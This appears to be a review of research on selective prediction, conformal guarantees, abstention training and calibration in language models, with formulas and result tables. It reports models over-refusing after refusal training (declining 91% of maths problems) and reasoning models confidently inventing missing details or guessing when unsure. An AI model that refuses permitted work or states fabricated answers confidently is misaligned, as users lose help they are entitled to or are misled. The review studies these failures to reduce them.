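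The cost c is often hard to set, for instance when an error harms a patient and a refusal takes up a doctor's time. A developer can instead limit the error rate on answered questions and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of questions to answer and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three versions lead to the same kind of strategy. The system gives its best answer when the chance of error is below a threshold, declines when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly on the threshold. With a limit on errors or a fixed share of answers, the score only has to rank questions by their chance of error, because the developer can find the threshold on labelled examples.

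### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field its standard measures. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it declines, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

coverage = average of g(x),

selective risk = average of (loss · g(x)) / coverage.

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and selective risk is the error rate on those answered. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the 30 answers with the lowest confidence include 15 of the errors. Declining those 30 leaves 70 answers with 5 errors, which is 70% coverage and a selective risk of 7.1%. Declining 30 questions at random would leave the risk at about 20%. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every possible coverage, and a lower curve means a better confidence score.

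Even a perfect score can't avoid declining some questions. If a model's error rate is μ and the target is α, the best it can do is decline only wrong answers. Declining a share a of all questions then leaves μ − a errors among 1 − a answers, so meeting the target requires

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In the example, reaching 7.1% would take at least 14 refusals, while the imperfect score needed 30. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates this minimum for five open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and a target error rate of 10%. The models got 44% of trivia questions wrong on average, so any method would have to decline at least 38% of them to meet the target. They got 80% wrong on a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google, which raised the minimum to 78%. The calculation needs only a sample of checked answers, so a company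 can do it before spending anything on a better score.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a classifier could avoid all errors. Their strategy is to answer only when every rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the labels contain no noise and the true rule is one of a finite list, the share of declined inputs shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. The result doesn't extend to infinite lists. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, they constructed a data source on which any strategy that guarantees zero errors must decline every input.

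### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 2% errors on a small sample may give 4% on the next one by chance. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that accounts for this variation. A developer chooses a limit on the selective risk and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The method then takes labelled examples that the network did not train on, sorts them by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.

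Suppose n examples are above the threshold and the network gets e of them wrong. The method calculates the error rate b that solves

sum from j = 0 to e of C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. If the true error rate were b, a result of e errors or fewer would have a probability of only δ, so the true rate is very probably below b. With no errors in 100 answers and δ = 0.001, b is 6.7%. With no errors in 1,000 answers, it is 0.7%.

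If b is under the limit, the method tries a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 25,000 examples require 15 steps. The method divides δ among the steps because b could be too low by chance at any of them.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result is on ImageNet, where they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five most probable. They guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with probability 99.9%. Under that limit, a 50-layer ResNet answered 59% of the test images, with a measured error rate of 1.9% on those images. When only the top choice counted, coverage was 26% under the same limit and 65% under a limit of 10%.

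The confidence score was the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel had used a year earlier. Geifman and El-Yaniv don't cite them and credit older work on rejection in neural networks, so the two lines of research seem to have arrived at this score separately. Dropout at test time did much worse on ImageNet, with a top-choice error of over 20% at 60% coverage, compared with 10% for softmax.

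### When the questions change

The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples. If the source changes, the threshold stays the same and the error rate is no longer guaranteed.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages by picking out a stretch of the text. It got 81% of questions right on SQuAD, the dataset it was trained on, but 18% to 48% on five other datasets. When its confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the others, so no single confidence threshold suits both.

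The model gets many unfamiliar questions right, so declining all of them would discard correct answers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer was right, using the lengths of the passage and the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on examples from SQuAD and one other collection, then tested it on a mix of questions from SQuAD and a third. The table gives coverage at two levels of accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of collections.

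| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with BERT also trained on the second collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the second collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, with 30 dropout runs per question | 60.0% | 35.0% |
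| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Kamath and colleagues cite Outlier Exposure but note that their own method rewards right answers on outliers instead of uniform uncertainty. The gains were largest when the second and third collections were alike, and no collection helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. In a sample of confident answers marked wrong from one pair of collections, 62% were acceptable but differed from the answer key.

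BERT is small by current standards, but newer models have the same problem. Kotte set thresholds for language models on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold whenever feedback arrived did not fix these cases, though it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually.

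### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the method in the late 1990s.

In the simplest form of conformal prediction, a developer takes 99 labelled examples and scores each by how badly the model did on it, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct class. To aim for sets that contain the correct class 90% of the time, the developer takes the 90th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new input, the system returns every class with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a photograph 50% for "cat", 40% for "dog" and 10% for "truck", the system returns {cat, dog}.

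If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however bad the model's probabilities are. A poor model makes the sets larger but no less reliable. Conformal researchers call this rate "coverage", which is different from the share of questions answered.

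A system can turn conformal prediction into a reject option by answering only when the set contains exactly one label. The error rate on those answers is higher than many users would expect. Suppose there are two classes, 5% of the sets miss the right label, no set is empty, and half the sets contain both labels. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the single-label sets, and 10% of the answers are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, report that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for this rate. They also distinguish two reasons for declining to answer: an ambiguous input, indicated by a set with both labels, and an input unlike the training data, indicated by an empty set.

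### Dropping uncertain claims

A language model has too many possible answers to list in a set. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) solves this by treating a vague statement as a set. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents the set of all exact birthplaces in Kentucky, and it is true if that set contains the real one. Deleting claims is the simplest way to make a text less specific and so enlarge its set.

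In Mohri and Hashimoto's system, GPT-4 splits a response into separate claims, writes five more responses to the same prompt, and counts how many of them contain each claim. This count measures output consistency. Mohri and Hashimoto cite both semantic entropy and the work of Tian and colleagues on stated confidence. For each labelled example, they find the lowest threshold above which every claim is true. The conformal calculation then picks one threshold for all future responses, and GPT-4 merges the claims that pass it into a new text. The system reduced one paragraph about the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his nationality, his region, his activism, and the years of his birth and death.

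Researchers checked 50 responses by hand for each of three tasks. For biographies, the share of responses without a false claim rose from about 30% to 80%, and about half the claims remained. The share rose by about 15 points on the other two tasks, with a quarter of the claims removed for questions from Google searches and a tenth for maths problems. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled examples. With only 25 examples to set the threshold, results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a target of 80% could easily produce 70%.

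An empty response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Suppose a filter empties 40 of 100 responses and 10 of the other 60 contain a falsehood. The filter meets a 90% target, although 17% of the non-empty responses are wrong. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on models that answer from supplied documents, including Qwen3 and gpt-oss. At strict targets, the filters often left empty or useless responses. The guarantee also failed when the questions changed or the researchers added distracting material. Small models that check whether a document supports a claim scored the claims as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

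Deleting claims works better for biographies than for reasoning, because a step in a proof may depend on a step that the filter has removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to handle such dependencies.

### Guarantees for language models in 2026

The older measures carried over to language models with the same formulas. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage and selective risk as El-Yaniv and Wiener did, and cites both their paper and the 2017 one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes COIN, a method that bounds the error rate on accepted answers with high probability, the same kind of guarantee that Geifman and El-Yaniv gave for image classifiers.

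Other methods offer different guarantees under similar names. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that samples responses until the set probably contains at least one acceptable answer, and another that limits the share of false answers among those selected from a batch. A company that shows users a single answer needs a limit on errors among accepted answers. A guarantee that one of several responses is acceptable would not help, because users couldn't tell which one it was.

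For language models, the guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same, because operators can change how a model runs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models on four datasets while varying the sampling temperature and quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. Either change can shift the scores enough to break the guarantee, so an operator who quantizes a model has to set the threshold again.

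## Teaching language models to abstain

The reject option keeps the decision to decline outside the model. A classifier produces an answer and a score, and a developer can move the threshold for declining without retraining. A chatbot usually has no separate rule, so when it lacks an answer, it has to write "I don't know" itself, which researchers call abstention. It still has a threshold in effect, since it tends to answer when its chance of being right is high enough and to decline otherwise. But the training examples or rewards set that threshold, so changing it requires retraining the model or changing the prompt.

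### Fine-tuning on what the model gets wrong

The obvious method is to fine-tune a model on examples of abstention. Experiments by Kang and colleagues showed that the examples have to match what that model knows.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model every training question once and compared its answers with the answer key. They kept the correct answer in each training example and added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right, or "I am unsure" if it hadn't. After fine-tuning, the model writes an answer and, when asked whether it is sure, adds one of the two phrases. It still answers when unsure, but an operator can hide the answers it labels "unsure".

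The researchers tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on factual questions and exam questions, and kept half of the subjects out of training. They ranked each model's answers by confidence, calculated the share of right answers above each cut-off, and averaged these shares. On the subjects left out of training, the largest model scored 77.3% on factual questions and 77.4% on exam questions, compared with 64.1% and 67.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller models gained at most slightly more than two points, and one lost more than three. The score also rises when a model gets more answers right, so better confidence estimates may explain only part of the gain.

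A single attempt is a noisy test of whether a model knows an answer. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues asked each question ten times, measured the entropy of the answers and labelled the more variable half "unsure". This variant generally scored higher and needed no answer key to sort the questions. However, it labels a question "sure" when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the training data mislabels the same consistent errors that semantic entropy fails to detect.

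Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, replaced answers with refusals. They sampled ten answers from Llama 2 chat models to each of 8,000 trivia questions and compared several ways of turning the samples into training examples:

- The one-in-ten rule counts a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right. The model trains on a right answer to each known question and on a stock apology for the others.
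- The confidence rule sorts questions in the same way but puts a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain" before each right answer, depending on how often the model succeeded.
- The proportional rule keeps all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with the apology. A question that the model gets right four times out of ten appears four times with an answer and six times with a refusal.

These rules imply different thresholds for abstaining. Under the one-in-ten rule, a model should attempt a question even if it gets it right only 10% of the time. Under the proportional rule, training pushes the model towards refusing a question with a probability of 60% if it gets that question right 40% of the time. Yang and colleagues always took the model's most probable output in their tests, so the model should decline most questions that it has less than about a 50% chance of getting right.

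The table gives results in percent for the 13-billion-parameter model on trivia and on questions from Google searches, which were not in the training data. "Rightly declined" is the share of refusals among questions that neither the original nor the trained model answered correctly. "Wrongly declined" is the share of refusals among questions that the original model answered correctly.

| Method | Trivia: rightly declined | Trivia: wrongly declined | Trivia: right answers | Searches: rightly declined | Searches: wrongly declined |
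|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Prompt that invites refusals, no training | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 19.8 | 5.0 |
| One-in-ten rule | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 | 31.0 | 9.8 |
| Confidence rule | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 13.6 |
| Proportional rule | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 |

The proportional rule produced the most refusals of both kinds, as its higher threshold would suggest. The share of previously correct answers that it turned into refusals also rose on unfamiliar questions, to almost a quarter. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the researchers chose because the model couldn't know the answers, the model declined 86% under the proportional rule and 34% under the one-in-ten rule. Ratings of the model's help with ordinary requests such as summaries barely changed.

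### Rewarding refusals

Fine-tuning on refusals can transfer badly to other tasks. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reported poor generalization and used reinforcement learning instead. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *TruthRL*. They fine-tuned a model on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled answers was right. On school maths problems, the fine-tuned model declined 91.3% of the questions and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right before. Refusals explain only part of this drop, because ordinary fine-tuning on CRAG cut maths accuracy to 16.3%. *TruthRL* calls its refusal training R-Tuning, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also describes R-Tuning as training on refusals, although Zhang and colleagues' main method kept the answers.

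Wei and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has a chance p of being right, attempting it earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, which is better than declining when p is above 50%.

The training algorithm samples a group of responses to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Abstaining scores above average when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, and below average when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The model's current ability therefore determines which questions it learns to decline, so nobody has to sort them in advance. Adding labels from such sorting did not help, possibly because they went out of date as the model learned.

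For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. In a group that contains only refusals and wrong answers, every response scores −1, so the algorithm does not favor refusals. Refusals almost disappeared early in training. The table shows average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG and three other question sets, with documents supplied in the prompt. Training used only CRAG.

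| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with refusals | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate reward for declining | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

Per 100 questions, the model trained with the separate reward gave about 8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Right answers fell most on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They dropped from 26.1% to 15.0% there, while wrong answers dropped from 73.7% to 15.9%. If the two models knew about the same amount, only about one in six of the declined MuSiQue questions would have been answered correctly, so most of the refusals were justified. On the school maths problems, the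 model trained with the separate reward got 84.6% right and declined only 2.7%.

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and declining earns r, a model with probability p of being right has a higher expected reward from answering when 2p − 1 > r, so the threshold for p is (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions. They conclude that 0 works best, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives 0 for declining. A hospital more concerned about errors would have reason to choose 0.5.

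Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that training collapses when every response in a group earns a negative reward. Its remedy, Anchor, adds a known correct response to the group, so there is always a correct one to strengthen.

### Why guessing pays

Wei and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues about why pretraining produces false statements and why later training doesn't remove them. The birthday example in the first section comes from Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper.

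The pretraining part turns a base model into a classifier. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training source with an equal number of random false ones. They count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 · (share of the mixture it sorts wrongly) − |V| / |E| − δ,

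where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training source give to the statements counted as valid. If the model sorts 10% of the mixture wrongly, at least about 20% of what it generates is false, minus the two corrections.

Both corrections are usually small. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining pushes it towards zero.

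The theorem helps explain why language models seldom misspell words but often invent dates. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a model can't work out a birthday missing from its training data from other people's birthdays. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

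The theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which covered arbitrary facts but not questions or refusals. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework defines truth only by the training source, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it stated a true fact that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 theorem avoids this because researchers can choose which statements count as errors.

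Developers could remove the errors after pretraining by teaching the model to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring discourages this, because developers choose models using tests that reward only right answers. On such a test, guessing a birthday earns a point about one time in 365, while "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, may rate declining below an answer with factual errors.

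*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in Nature, compares two models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. When the instructions said that only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

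### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with a chance p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, the same as in TruthRL, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

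This is Chow's rule again. The Nature version also gives an equivalent scale on which a right answer earns 1, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. The points lost are 0, 1 − t and 1, which are Chow's costs with c = 1 − t. The 2025 preprint doesn't cite Chow, but the Nature version cites his 1970 paper and calls error penalties a classic approach.

Kalai and colleagues also propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer before it answers, and doing this in the main tests instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model that responds correctly to any stated penalty again has an adjustable threshold, much like a classifier's. Researchers can check this by comparing its right and wrong answers at several penalties, without asking it how confident it is.

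Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not solve the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search fails. They also dispute that hallucination is inevitable. A program could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed list and saying "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. They accept that their tests state a confidence target, which users rarely do, and so are less like real use. They also accept that their three categories leave no room for a cautious "I would guess" and don't separate trivial mistakes from dangerous ones.

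It is less clear how much the tests cause the guessing. The mathematics shows which behaviour scores highest, but not that developers train for it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy than o4-mini, so developers can resist the incentive. The TruthRL comparison is better evidence that rewards matter, because refusals almost vanished when Wei and colleagues changed the reward.

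### Questions that nobody could answer

A model should also abstain when the question itself has no definite answer. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, a good assistant asks for the weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain. Each question has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on opinion, concerns events after the model's training, lacks a necessary detail or leaves the user's intention unclear. The maths and science questions are standard problems with everything before the final question deleted. A response counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out the problem with the question. A small language model made these judgements, with 88% accuracy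 on a sample that people had checked.

Kirichenko and colleagues mainly measured the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B did best on average. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A model that abstained on every question would get a perfect score on this measure, but the models seldom abstained on questions they should have answered.

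Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, made by further training Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, abstained 24% less on average than the originals. The drop also occurred in maths and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning most. The models often invented details missing from the questions, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer raised accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain.

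In Tülu 3, an open model family with published versions from each stage of post-training, abstention fell during the stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. This suggests a possible cause and fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, since that reward gives no credit for a sensible refusal. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

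### Refusals and errors in early 2026

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four newer reasoning models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using default settings. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives percentages calculated from the published scores, so each may be off by a point or two.

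| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

All four companies have since released newer models, and because SimpleQA is hard by design, these are not error rates for everyday questions. The models differed in how they behaved when nobody stated a penalty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 rarely declined, although they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions but was right on only 55% of those it answered, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

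The safeguard cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. Every model also gave fewer right answers with it, so a ranking by accuracy would favor the models without the safeguard.

When the instructions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. Stating the scoring also helped without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models therefore adjusted their thresholds for answering, but not far enough. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, where always answering "I don't know" would have scored zero.

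## Whether calibrated confidence shows that a model knows what it knows

A chatbot that declines the questions it would get wrong, or gives a confidence that matches its accuracy, seems to know what it knows. That description can cover four different claims, and each asks for more than the one before it:

- Calibration: the model's confidence matches its accuracy on average.
- Discrimination: its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.
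- Self-specific knowledge: its confidence draws on information about that particular model, which an outside observer would lack.
- Sincerity: the model reports this confidence honestly.

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the kind of self-knowledge that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an example. People can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, but others have to infer it from outward signs.

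### Calibration without discrimination

A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Current models show milder versions of this gap. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them attempt it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The table gives some of the results.

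| Model and questions | When asked | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | before answering | 0.071 | 0.656 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | before answering | 0.188 | 0.500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maths | after answering | 0.108 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | before answering | 0.341 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | after answering | 0.315 | 0.751 |

Claude's trivia result had the lowest calibration error in the English tests, but a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one only about two times in three. On logic puzzles, calibration was poor but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The maths and logic figures may partly reflect a 450-token limit on each response, which could have cut off long solutions.

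Low calibration error also depended on the kind of question. When Kale translated the trivia into Marathi, Claude's calibration error before answering rose only from 0.071 to 0.122. On 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local news, it rose to 0.378, and the AUROC fell to 0.558. The two Marathi sets differ in more than their subject, so local knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers by cause, and average confidence was highest for answers with invented facts, at 0.84 before the model answered and 0.76 afterwards.

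### Confidence that follows consistency

Good discrimination doesn't establish self-specific knowledge, because some questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models' predictions of success mostly reflected this general difficulty. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what a model learns when developers train it to predict its own accuracy.

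They used ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Its output consistency was

1 − H(p) / log M,

where H(p) is the entropy of its probabilities over the M options. This is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its output consistency is 0.88.

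The researchers trained each model to predict its accuracy before it answered, using LoRA adapters and a small probe on its hidden states. They tested the models on whole topics left out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. The gain therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of measuring confidence with a probe instead of a stated number.

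The average of 0.73 hides two different behaviours. For Qwen3.5 9B trained and tested on medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). When the model kept choosing the same wrong option, its confidence was high. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy on many questions was close to zero. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, with correlations of 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy.

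Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test set was similar to the arithmetic training sets, whereas the medical test covered separate fields such as ophthalmology. Two other results support this explanation. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Across about 38,600 test questions, confidence also tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions got further from the training questions.

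The researchers compare the accuracy signal to what an outsider could learn from watching the model's results on certain topics. They compare the consistency signal to looking inward, since it is available for any question. The model learned the consistency signal early in training. That signal survived when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, so the probe was not simply copying the final probabilities. The accuracy signal largely disappeared there.

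This plausibly explains why such training helps and where it stops helping. A false belief that a model absorbed from its training data can produce the same internal signal as a true one, so training for calibration doesn't remove the blind spot of semantic entropy, which misses errors that the model repeats every time. Yax and colleagues did not test whether a different model could have predicted the consistency equally well, so their experiment doesn't settle whether even this signal is specific to the model itself. They also didn't test large models, open-ended questions or reasoning.

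### A shared sense of difficulty

One direct way to test whether a model has knowledge specific to itself is to compare it with other models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models for a yes or no on whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, maths and scientific programming. The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

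On the knowledge questions, one shared scale of difficulty explained most of the variation in the answers. The models largely agreed on which questions were hard but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered "no". The scale was only a moderate guide to real difficulty. On general knowledge, its correlation with the models' actual performance was 0.59 over all questions, but only 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

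Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models. Suppose Claude answers "yes" to a question and Gemini answers "no". If each model's confidence reflects its own abilities, Claude should do better than Gemini on such questions. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlations were 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad maths and 0.072 on MATH, an easier collection of maths problems.

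Even these small correlations can be explained by differences in overall ability. A strong model answers "yes" more often than a weak one and also gets more questions right, which produces a positive correlation even if neither model can tell which particular questions it will get right. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH. On MATH, it came mainly from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model, and the reasoning models had often solved the problem while considering whether they could.

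In a second experiment, the researchers chose a typical model for each benchmark and asked it the same yes-or-no question 20 times. The table gives the AUROC of three predictors of whether that model would get a question right: its own share of "yes" answers, the share of "yes" answers among all the models, and a simple classifier that uses the question and counts of features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence.

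| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgement | All models' judgement | Classifier on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Olympiad maths | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
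| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The group's judgement predicted a model's success at least about as well as the model's own in every row. Part of that advantage comes from averaging, which removes noise, so the result doesn't prove that the model's own judgement added nothing. In four of the seven rows, the classifier did better than the model's final yes or no, which suggests that the reasoning text contained information that the final answer left out.

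The design limits what the negative result can show. A yes-or-no answer can't distinguish 55% confidence from 95%, so the comparison could miss knowledge specific to each model that appears only in how confident it is. In the main experiment, each model answered once at a temperature of zero, which turns a near tie into a firm position. Moran and Whiting also excluded by definition any judgement that a model reaches by trying the problem, although this is a sensible way to find out and useful to a user. The design covers only what models state, not information that stays in their hidden states.

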